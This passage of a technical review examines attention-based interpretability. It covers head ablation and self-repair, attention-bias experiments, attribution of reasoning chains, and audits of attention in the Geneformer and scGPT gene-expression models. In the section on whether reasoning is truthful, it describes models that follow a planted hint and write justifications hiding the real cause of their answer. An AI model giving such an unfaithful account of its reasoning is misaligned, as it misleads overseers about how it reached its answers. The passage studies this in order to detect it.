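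Across checkpoints, zeroing the two heads' matrices lowered R² by 0.03 more than zeroing the control heads' matrices, and resetting them lowered it by 0.05 more. These extra losses are large because the intact model's R² was only 0.15, and they amount to 21% and 33% of it. Where these heads attend therefore affects how well the small model separates meanings.

The ablations used only the original sentences, in which the disambiguating word always came directly before the noun, so they don't show whether the heads attend to that word because it disambiguates or because of its position. When Rivière and Trott wrote "friendly sort of lamb" instead, the head with the 76% figure attended mainly to "of", though it did attend more to modifiers than to preceding words in general.

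In the 410-million-parameter model, disturbing six selected heads lowered R² by only 0.001 more than disturbing matched controls, averaged over layers. In the last layer, which had the best R², there was no difference. This model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller one, and Rivière and Trott suggest that their functions overlap. The damage was visible in the first twelve layers but had disappeared by the final ones.

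### Later components can make up for a removed head

A null result like this one doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant, because later parts of the model may compensate. McGrath and colleagues showed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual sentences. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit (the raw score) of the predicted token, and its total effect, which is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated, including through changes in later layers.

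In most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because losing a layer should also harm the layers that use its output. In the researchers' main example, ablating the attention in layer 18 caused the attention in layer 20 to contribute more. They named this response the Hydra effect, though it only partly replaced what was lost. Some later feed-forward layers also lowered the predicted token's logit less than they had before the ablation.

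Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and to ordinary text from the models' training data. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The rest of the model has made up for 60% of the head's lost contribution. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

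Part of it comes from simple rescaling. Before producing its logits, a model divides the final vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, which lowers the factor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

With a logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, this gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. How often the scale factor falls also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the factor fell on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing.

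*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compensation can hide in a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads that write this name, plus eight backup heads.

When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, the difference between the logits of the two names fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or by 11%. This drop understates how much the main heads contribute to the preference for "Mary", because the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Removing all eleven heads together reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from removing each head individually.

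A backup head may do almost nothing in the intact model, so ablating heads one at a time can miss it as well. Gong and colleagues score each head by how much its ablation effect grows after a given set of heads is removed. This score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The figure dropped to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

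The method works less well where nobody has already mapped the circuit. In 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, the rank agreement between the score and directly measured compensation averaged only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to identify the main heads first, and they may miss a head whose own ablation seems harmless.

### Opposition that was there before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a component that seems to compensate for an ablated one was already opposing its signal, and that ablation merely lifts this opposition. The terms "backup" and "repair" suggest instead that the component reacts to the loss. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of four models' preference for the right verdict. In Gemma-2-9B, a later neuron lowered that preference by 2.1 in the intact model, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the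 researchers weakened and then reversed the main neurons' signal.

They describe a later component's contribution at dose λ as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning that it works against the main signal. A component that switched on only after a loss would stay flat as the dose fell, then rise below some dose. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three doses and used them to predict the values at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 neurons and other directions in the models' weights, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

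This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task. The researchers concede that it doesn't rule out other smooth curves, and it covers mainly one kind of question with a one-word answer. They also picked components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures needn't conflict, because replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector.

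Both processes may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, until they had almost stopped. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backups didn't produce the same growth, so the backups seem to respond through less direct routes.

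On either account, a small total effect correctly measures how the output changes when the head is missing. Finding out whether the head contributes in the intact model also requires measuring its direct effect, holding later components fixed, or removing several heads together. The same applies to transformers that read other kinds of sequence, such as Geneformer, a model of gene expression.

### Raising attention instead of removing it

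If attention to certain words helps a model, more of it might help further. Dangal and Shakya, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with function words, by which they mean articles, common prepositions and punctuation. Their idea was that these tokens act as relays that carry context forward through a sentence. They added a bias to the match scores before the softmax, in every head of every layer:

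a_j′ = softmax(s_j + B_j), with B_j = δ for function words and 0 for all other tokens

They tried values of δ from 0.1 to 2. They report that at δ = 2, attention to function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm, up to 5.0 points |
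| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at distances of 10–30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through how much attention they get. To support this, they ran another experiment that inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens away by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words.

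The null results are weaker than they look. The researchers checked the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, not at the long distances where they report most of the missing benefit. They ran the LLaMA models with only two seeds, which they acknowledge is very few. The largest harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B came from the smallest bias, 0.1, which hardly changes the weights, whereas a real effect would normally grow with the bias.

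The size of the rise is puzzling too. A bias of 2 multiplies a function word's attention relative to any other token's by e², or about 7.4. If function words had 30% of a position's attention, the bias should raise their share to 76%. A rise of about 20% would fit only if they already had around 80%, or if the average included other tokens. The outcome measure is also in some doubt, because the table reports percentage points of "degradation", which the paper treats as behaviour but defines by a formula for how far attention falls with distance.

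A further experiment compared models on recalling a name from earlier in a text. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, and OPT ranked the right name first more often (84% of trials against 58.5%). Dangal and Shakya say this result is the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict, but the model that kept more attention did better. Better evidence for their view is that both models did better at longer distances, where attention was lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

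Even a flawless null result would apply only to this particular bias, which pushed every head towards the same words, including heads that had been attending usefully to something else. Later layers may also have compensated. More selective interventions have changed behaviour. Kadem and Zheng report that interventions on selected heads have suppressed toxic outputs and changed the meaning of a model's text, though these weren't tests of raising attention to chosen words. The Laya knockout, which cut only selected links, also sharply reduced how often the model followed a misplaced name.

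## Testing attributions of long outputs and reasoning steps

Most of the tests so far measured a simple output, such as a class or the next word. Language models also write whole paragraphs, and reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. An explanation of one sentence in such an output has to identify which parts of the prompt and of the model's own earlier text led to it.

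### Measuring an effect on text

A response of 4,000 tokens contains about 8 million pairs of an earlier and a later token, so researchers usually score sentences or source documents instead. They also need a new measure of effect. If someone deletes a sentence from the prompt, the model may write a different response, and there is no obvious way to subtract one paragraph from another. The usual solution is to keep the original response and calculate how probable it is after the deletion. For a sentence y of n tokens that follows a context c, the average log probability per token is

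L(y | c) = (1/n) × [log P(y_1 | c) + log P(y_2 | c, y_1) + … + log P(y_n | c, y_1, …, y_(n−1))]

An earlier sentence's influence is how much L, the mean log-probability of the tokens in y, falls when that sentence is deleted. Suppose y has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the deletion lowers the first to 0.3 but leaves the second unchanged. L then falls from −0.16 to −0.71, a drop of 0.55. The second probability can stay at 0.8 because the model is given the original first token, even if it would have written a different one.

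This measure favors exact wording. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write biographies from lists of facts and used eight methods to select the facts behind a sentence. They compared the sentence's log probability given only the selected facts with its log probability when those facts were removed. Selecting facts by the words they shared with the sentence ranked first of the eight methods. It ranked sixth when they instead let the model write a new text and checked whether it implied the original sentence.

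Both measures concern which text influenced the output, but people who read a chain of thought often want to know whether it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for both, and they say that their method addresses only influence.

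### Credit that passes through earlier steps

Suppose a prompt gives three facts: Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens, gives away 5 pens, and sells the rest for 2 euros each. When asked how much she earns, the model writes three steps. The table shows made-up, simplified attention shares for each step.

| Step | Boxes | Gift | Price | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
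| 2: 12 − 5 = 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| 3: 7 × 2 = 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A heatmap of attention from the last step to the prompt highlights only the price. This correctly shows which part of the prompt the last step used directly, but the answer also depends on the number of boxes, which affects the last step through the written 12 and 7.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass credit back along such routes. If A_t,i is the share of step t's direct influence that comes from i, the credit of a prompt sentence p for step t is

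C_t(p) = A_t,p + Σ_i A_t,i × C_i(p)

where the sum runs over the earlier steps. The boxes get a credit of 1 for step 1, 0.5 for step 2 and 0.25 for step 3. The gift also gets 0.25 for step 3, and the price gets 0.5. Attention rollout does something similar across layers, whereas this method, called CAGE, does it across generated sentences.

The shares can come from any attribution method. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. A sentence that makes a later step less likely therefore gets no credit for that step, and the credit for producing a stock phrase such as "Let me think" still sums to 1 even if the phrase depends on almost nothing. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing either rule made the results much worse.

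They tested five attribution methods with and without the graph on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. One method multiplied attention, summed over heads and layers, by Integrated Gradients. Another, perturbation, replaced one sentence at a time with end-of-sequence tokens. To judge how well each method ranked the prompt sentences, they replaced the sentences with the same tokens, from most to least important, and tracked the output's probability. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, where lower is better.

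| Model | Attention × gradients, direct | With graph | Perturbation, direct | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.268 | 0.239 | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.315 | 0.302 | 0.238 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

The graph improved all 40 results on these problems, by an average of 16%. It also improved all 40 results for the 8-billion-parameter models on two other tasks, by an average of 11%. Some of the gains were tiny, such as a change from 0.185 to 0.184. On the arithmetic problems, the attention-based method improved by only 2% to 11%, compared with 21% to 26% for perturbation. For three of the four models, attention with the graph still did worse than perturbation without it. The test favours perturbation because both use the same replacement, but missing indirect routes seem to explain only a small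 part of attention's poor results here.

Walker and Ewetz also measured coverage, the proportion of relevant prompt sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. In the pen example, an equal share is a third. Direct attention gives all its credit within the prompt to the price, so its coverage is 0, while the graph's shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 give a coverage of 1. On the arithmetic problems, the graph raised coverage in 17 of 20 cases, by 40% on average over all 20. However, this score assumes that the model relies about equally on every fact a person would need, so it is closer to a test of plausibility.

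A deletion test can also miss indirect influence. If someone deletes the sentence about the boxes but leaves "12 − 5 = 7" in place, the model can still easily predict "7 × 2 = 14". To detect the influence of the boxes, the tester has to score the first step as well or let the model write its reasoning again.

### Removing earlier steps one at a time

AttriCoT, a method by Wei and colleagues, divides the prompt, the chain of thought and the final answer into units, mostly sentences or paragraphs. It removes one unit at a time, runs the model on the remaining text, and records the average log probability of every later unit. A text with 65 units therefore needs 65 runs, plus one for the original.

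AttriCoT then fits a linear model in which each unit's log probability is a constant plus a contribution from every earlier unit that is still present. The default version removes each unit once, on its own, and puts no penalty on the coefficients. The linear model therefore fits the data exactly, and each coefficient equals the ordinary leave-one-out score, which is the fall in log probability when that unit is removed. A second version also removes random pairs of units.

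To compare methods, they took each method's ranking of the units before a given step, removed the top k, and recorded the fall in that step's log probability. They increased k from 0 to 20% of the earlier units. Suppose there are ten earlier units. If the log probability falls by 0.8 after one removal and by 1.0 after two, the area under the curve is

0.1 × (0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.13

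If the ranking reversed the same two units, and the first removal lowered the log probability by only 0.2, the area would be 0.07. Steps have different numbers of earlier units, so Wei and colleagues converted k to a proportion and interpolated each curve onto a common grid before averaging. Their published areas are on a larger scale, so only differences between methods matter.

They also tried a cheaper method that intervenes on attention:

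1. Run the model once on the full text and store the attention weights and value vectors.
2. In one layer, set all heads' weights on the chosen unit to zero and rescale the others, as in attention knockout.
3. Pass the result through the rest of that layer and straight to the final component that produces token probabilities, skipping any layers in between.
4. Compare the new log probabilities with the original ones.

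In a second version, they fine-tuned this shortcut on ten examples to reproduce AttriCoT's log probabilities.

The next table gives the areas for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Larger areas are better. The first three models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning models. The third method, from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), also removes one unit at a time in this comparison, but measures the shift in the whole distribution over next tokens. For the fourth method, Wei and colleagues asked language models to rank the units, and the table shows the best result for each model.

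| Method | DeepSeek Llama-8B | DeepSeek Qwen-14B | DeepSeek Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single removals | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, with pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Method of Bogdan and colleagues | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
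| Attention in one layer, fine-tuned | 101.4 | 111.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |

The better attention version reached only 35% to 51% of the area for single removals. These figures favor attention, because the table shows the best of five layers for each model. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the version without fine-tuning scored from 49.1 to 87.4, depending on the layer.

This is weak evidence against attention weights in general, because the shortcut changes a single layer and ignores most of the effect on later layers. The comparison also favors AttriCoT, because the first unit it removes is by definition the one whose removal lowers the log probability most, so no other ranking can beat it at k = 1. The comparison includes no random ranking, although Basu and Chakraborty had found that removing random reasoning steps can do as much damage as removing the highlighted ones.

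On four further datasets, AttriCoT with single removals had the largest area in 15 of 16 cases among methods that needed similar amounts of computation. Wei and colleagues did not test the attention method on these datasets. AttriCoT's scores suggest that a step's influence falls quickly over the next few steps and then levels off. The prompt matters most at the start of the reasoning and again from about halfway through. Wei and colleagues suspect that models return to the question to check their answers, but they haven't confirmed this.

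### Learning which heads to use

The small model that *Learning to Attribute with Attention* trains to predict the effects of removal has one coefficient for each attention head. The score of a source i, such as a sentence in a document, is

score_i = Σ_h θ_h × a_h,i

where a_h,i is the total weight that head h puts on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence. A plain average gives every head the same coefficient θ_h. In the earlier example with one idle head and one that attended to "waste", a coefficient of 0 for the idle head would leave "waste" with the top score.

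To learn the coefficients, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* takes 2,000 examples and, 32 times in each, blocks attention to about half the tokens, chosen at random. It then chooses the coefficients whose predictions correlate best with the measured changes in the response's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring the sources of a new response then takes less than half as long as a single run.

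The paper tested attribution to supplied documents with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and attribution to a model's own reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One test measured how much log probability fell after removing the five top sources. The other measured the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing sources at random. The learned scores consistently beat gradients and average attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did very badly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

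Finding the useful heads requires first measuring many ablation effects. Because the same ablations are used for both training and evaluation, a separate check is valuable. On HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant to the question, dropping the low-scoring passages improved the model's answers more than dropping passages with low average attention.

The learned scores describe direct influence. When the method attributes a final response to both a document and the reasoning, it can remove a fact from the document while keeping a reasoning step that repeats it. The fact may then get a low score even though the reasoning depended on it.

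Rezaee and colleagues tested attention without learned coefficients. They averaged the last layer's attention over heads and checked whether the prompt sentence it ranked highest was among the two with the highest leave-one-out scores. It was in 43% of cases, compared with 12% for rollout and 76% for a version of LIME that uses log probabilities. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so a random choice would succeed roughly 13% of the time if there were no ties. These figures call for some caution because word matching scored 100% against leave-one-out, LIME and gradients, even though those methods often disagreed with one another.

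### Attention, suppression and resampling

Bogdan and colleagues let a model continue from many points in its own reasoning, because scoring a fixed text can't show how the reasoning would have developed if an earlier sentence had been different. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought per problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

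To measure the importance of each sentence in a model's reasoning, researchers generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place. From the second group, they used only continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning. The importance score was the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers. Plans and expressions of doubt, such as decisions to go back and reconsider, scored higher than calculations.

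In a simpler test, the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This time, calculations changed the answers most. This is probably because a plan often determines which calculations follow, so the model will do them even if one sentence comes out differently.

The same thing could happen in the pen example. If the model writes another sentence instead of "3 × 4 = 12", it will probably still work out the 12 a little later, so resampling gives the original sentence a low score. Blocking attention to "3 × 4 = 12" may also have little effect on the last step, because "12 − 5 = 7" is still in the text. The two scores would be low for different reasons, and neither would show that the multiplication was unnecessary.

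Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures based on attention. The first uses what they call receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads attended to largely the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though the correlation was already 0.45 among randomly selected heads. Removing receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than removing random heads did. The second measure, attention suppression, blocks attention to a sentence in every layer and head and records how much the predictions for each later sentence change.

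| Measures compared | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |

The tests agree most about types of sentence. Plans and expressions of doubt received much attention from receiver heads and had large effects in resampling, while calculations scored low on both. The tests agree much less about individual sentences. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, whereas suppression is meant to isolate direct ones. These are reasons to expect correlations below 1, but a correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Some of that correlation may also come from distance, if nearby sentences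 affect each other more under both measures. Receiver-head attention can suggest which sentences to resample, but it is a poor substitute for resampling them.

### Whether the reasoning is truthful

A step can influence the answer without truthfully reporting how the model reached that answer. Suppose someone adds a hint to the pen problem that the answer is 14, and the model adopts that answer and writes the three calculations to fit. Removing "12 − 5 = 7" may still make "7 × 2 = 14" less probable, because the last step repeats the 7. The removal test would correctly show that one step influenced the next, but the chain of thought would leave out the hint, which was the real reason for the answer. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which models given incorrect hints wrote elaborate but false justifications.

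Conversely, a model may work out 14 internally in the way its text describes, so removing the written steps hardly changes the answer. The steps are then accurate even though they have little influence on the answer.

One way to look for an omitted cause is to remove the hint from the prompt and have the model write new reasoning and a new answer many times. If the answers change and the original reasoning never mentioned the hint, that reasoning left out something that affected the answer. Keeping the original reasoning in place would make this test much weaker, because the written calculations lead to 14 with or without the hint.

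## A full audit of attention in gene-expression models

Researchers can rarely check an attention heatmap for text against anything other than human readers' opinions. For gene-expression models, they can compare attention with the results of experiments in which biologists reduce a gene's activity in living cells and see which other genes respond.

These models process a cell like a sentence, with genes as tokens. Geneformer takes a cell's genes as a sequence sorted by how active they are. scGPT gives each gene a token that combines its name with its measured activity, so the model's input is closer to a set. Both learn by predicting hidden parts of a cell's data from the rest. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and biologists draw these relationships as a network of links from regulator to target. An attention head also produces a number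 for every ordered pair of genes, and both models' developers presented attention as a way to infer the network.

CRISPR interference provides the outside check. Researchers use it to suppress one gene in many cells, then compare the activity of all other genes with that in untreated cells. The results are imperfect evidence of which genes directly regulate which. Suppose gene A activates gene B, gene B activates gene C, and each link passes on half of any change. Suppressing A by 1 unit lowers B by 0.5 and C by 0.25, so C responds even though A doesn't regulate it directly. A real link can also produce almost no response if the cell compensates.

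### Attention, correlation and variance

The most extensive audit is *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a single-author preprint from February reporting 37 analyses of Geneformer and scGPT. A journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), appeared in *BMC Genomics* in July with extra controls and a narrower conclusion.

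The main test used a Geneformer model with 324 heads, 18 in each of 18 layers, and K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells.

1. Run the model on 2,000 untreated cells and collect the attention weights between genes in layer 13.
2. Average them over the layer's heads and then over cells, which gives one score for each ordered pair of genes.
3. For each suppressed gene, rank about 2,000 other genes by their score with it.
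4. Compare the ranking with the genes whose activity changed in the experiment.

Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 beforehand because, in brain cells, its attention best matched known regulatory links. The measure of success is AUROC. If each affected gene is paired with each unaffected gene, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the affected gene has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two affected genes score 0.5 and 0.2, and three unaffected genes score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the affected gene scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

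| Score for a possible target gene | AUROC | Depends on which gene was suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 13 | 0.704 | Yes |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 | Yes |
| Variance of the target's activity | 0.881 | No |
| Average activity of the target | 0.84 | No |
| Share of cells in which the target goes undetected | 0.81 | No |

The first two rows cover 280 suppressed genes. The other rows cover 151, and correlation scored 0.696 on those. Attention from a model trained on 30 million cells therefore did no better than a correlation computed from one dataset.

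Ranking genes by variance gives the same list whichever gene the experimenters suppressed, so the ranking contains no information about which gene regulates which. It still predicts the affected genes much better than attention does, because a highly variable gene is more likely to show a detectable change after almost any disturbance. An AUROC of 0.704 is therefore not evidence by itself that attention reflects regulatory links.

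Other layers didn't change this conclusion. Layer 15 scored highest, at 0.743, but beat correlation for only 161 of the 280 suppressed genes. Kendiukhov also tried a score based on value vectors, which measures the similarity between the vectors that two genes receive from attention. It reached only 0.587. This score doesn't test Kobayashi and colleagues' length correction, because two genes can receive similar information without either supplying any to the other.

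### The incremental-value test

A weaker predictor can still add something to a stronger one. To check this, Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression for whether target t changes when gene g is suppressed:

log-odds = b_0 + b_1 mean_t + b_2 variance_t + b_3 undetected_t + b_4 attention_g,t

Only the last term depends on the suppressed gene. Fitting the regression with and without that term shows what attention adds to simple facts about the target gene. The data were 559,720 gene pairs, 2.8% of which showed a change. The regression was always tested on suppressed genes that had not been used to fit it.

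Without attention, the AUROC was 0.895. Adding attention changed it by −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0. Adding correlation instead changed it by −0.002. The results were similar with decision trees, which can capture non-linear effects, and with target genes that the predictor hadn't seen. The largest gain on any measure was 0.009 in average precision across thresholds, which is a relative improvement of less than 4%.

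This null result might only mean that the test is insensitive. The journal version therefore includes a simulation of 300 genes with a known network, where adding a pairwise score raised AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. With shuffled answers, the change stayed between −0.04 and 0.06. However, Kendiukhov rescaled the simulated genes so their variance carried no information about which were targets. The simulation shows that the test can detect a strong signal when gene-level features are of little use, but not that it can detect a weak one when the AUROC is already 0.895.

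### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov next ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets. The best five heads had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with an average of 0.58. If the model used regulatory information in these heads, removing them should have made its attention worse at predicting the experimental results. The table gives the fall in AUROC from the original 0.704.

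| Heads removed | Highest-ranked heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing high-ranked heads never lowered AUROC by a statistically significant amount. Removing 20 random heads did, lowering it to 0.697, and Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. This is doubtful because removing 50 random heads had almost no effect (last row), so the result for 20 may depend on which heads were drawn. It would have been better to compare against many random sets, as Huang did with 1,000 in GPT-2.

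Replacing the attention of the top 5 heads with uniform weights changed AUROC by 0.0004, which was statistically significant but far too small to matter. Replacing that of the top 10 changed it by 0.0002. Doing the same to 10 random heads changed AUROC by 0.003. Zeroing the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15 had no effect, while zeroing the one in layer 8 lowered AUROC by 0.005.

To check that the interventions affected the model, Kendiukhov measured how far each one turned the model's internal vectors. The largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) ranged from 0.023 to 0.190 across the six interventions tested. Giving uniform attention to the top 10 heads moved the model's final output 23 times as far as giving it to 10 random heads. These checks covered the uniform-attention and feed-forward interventions but not the removal of heads.

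The interventions did change the model, but perhaps too late in it to affect the score. The starting AUROC of 0.704 is also the score for layer 13. If all these tests read the attention weights in layer 13, no change made after that point could affect the result. That would explain why zeroing the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15 and removing all 18 heads of layer 14 both made exactly no difference. Attention matches TRRUST best in the late layers, so many of the high-ranked heads probably come too late as well. They would then have a large effect on the final output and almost none on the measured score, as Kendiukhov found. Repeating the experiment with attention read from the last layer would show whether this explanation is right.

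The journal version adds a test on scGPT, which has 96 heads. This time the outcome was how well the remaining attention matched TRRUST in 100 cells from each of three tissues.

| Tissue | AUROC, intact model | Fall, top 20 heads removed | Fall, 20 random heads removed (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | 0.039 | 0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | 0.046 | 0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | 0.781 | 0.101 | 0.067 ± 0.045 |

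The high-ranked heads were not consistently more important than random ones. Kendiukhov describes this as the same pattern seen in Geneformer and attributes it to redundancy across the whole network. But removing a fifth of scGPT's heads noticeably lowered AUROC, so the results for the two models match only in that the ranking failed to identify especially important heads.

### Evidence in favour of attention

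The link between attention and correlation in K562 cells didn't hold in other cells. The figures for RPE1, a retinal cell line, come from layer 15, and the others come from layer 13.

| Experiment | Genes altered | Attention | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562, genes suppressed | 280 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| K562, genes activated | 77 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| RPE1, genes suppressed | 1,251 | 0.748 | 0.658 |

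In RPE1, the gene-level features alone reached 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov infers that attention there is merely a better stand-in for those features than correlation is. Someone who had tested only RPE1 could have reported that attention finds regulation that correlation misses. The tie in K562 is also less certain than it appears, since attention led by an average of 0.060 in a separate analysis in the same work.

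Attention reflects some known biology. In K562 cells, the first of Geneformer's layers was the best match for a database of protein interactions (AUROC 0.640), while layer 15 was the best match for TRRUST (0.750, against 0.649 for correlation). Attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST links after controlling for the correlation between the two genes, but lost most of it after controlling for gene-level features, which lowered layer 13's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54. So attention's match with TRRUST seems to come mainly from properties of single genes, and "co-expression" in the preprint's title describes it poorly. The evidence is also thin, because only 175 TRRUST links fell among the genes tested. In RPE1 cells, attention barely beat chance at finding a transcription factor's targets (0.559).

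Averaging over different cell types might hide links that exist in only one type. Kendiukhov therefore proposes scoring groups of similar cells separately and reports up to 1.85 times better recovery of known links in brain data. But the preprint's supplement lists the same ratio for simulated data. On Geneformer's actual attention in brain cells, the method raised AUROC by at most 0.060, and it brought no improvement in layer 13.

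### Testing the model and testing biology

Comparing attention weights with CRISPR experiments tests whether the weights reflect gene regulation in cells, not whether they are faithful to the model. Suppose gene C controls both A and B. A model can then use A's activity to predict B's hidden activity, and a large attention weight from B to A may correctly reflect that. Suppressing A in a cell would leave B unchanged, so the heatmap would be faithful to the model but wrong about regulation. Training on untreated cells does little to make a model distinguish this case from one where A regulates B.

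The incremental-value test is therefore strong evidence against using attention to predict which genes an experiment will affect, but it provides little evidence about faithfulness. The ablations change the model's computation, but they measure how well the result agrees with biology. A direct test of faithfulness would remove A from the input and measure how much the model's prediction for B changes. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* reports a comparison closer to this in a graph model of gene activity in blood. When the researchers perturbed genes, those with more attention tended to affect the predictions less, with correlations as low as −0.57. The cohort was small, and the model was neither Geneformer nor scGPT.

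### A simulated network with known regulation

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided the gaps in biological databases by simulating 128 genes whose regulation they knew completely. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million simulated cells, added a component that predicts the effects of altering a gene, and trained the combined model further on altered cells. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, rather than attention weights, to trace each predicted activity back to the input.

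If the matrix A holds the strengths of all direct links and γ marks the altered gene, the simulation gives two correct answers:

direct effects = Aγ

total effects = −A⁻¹γ

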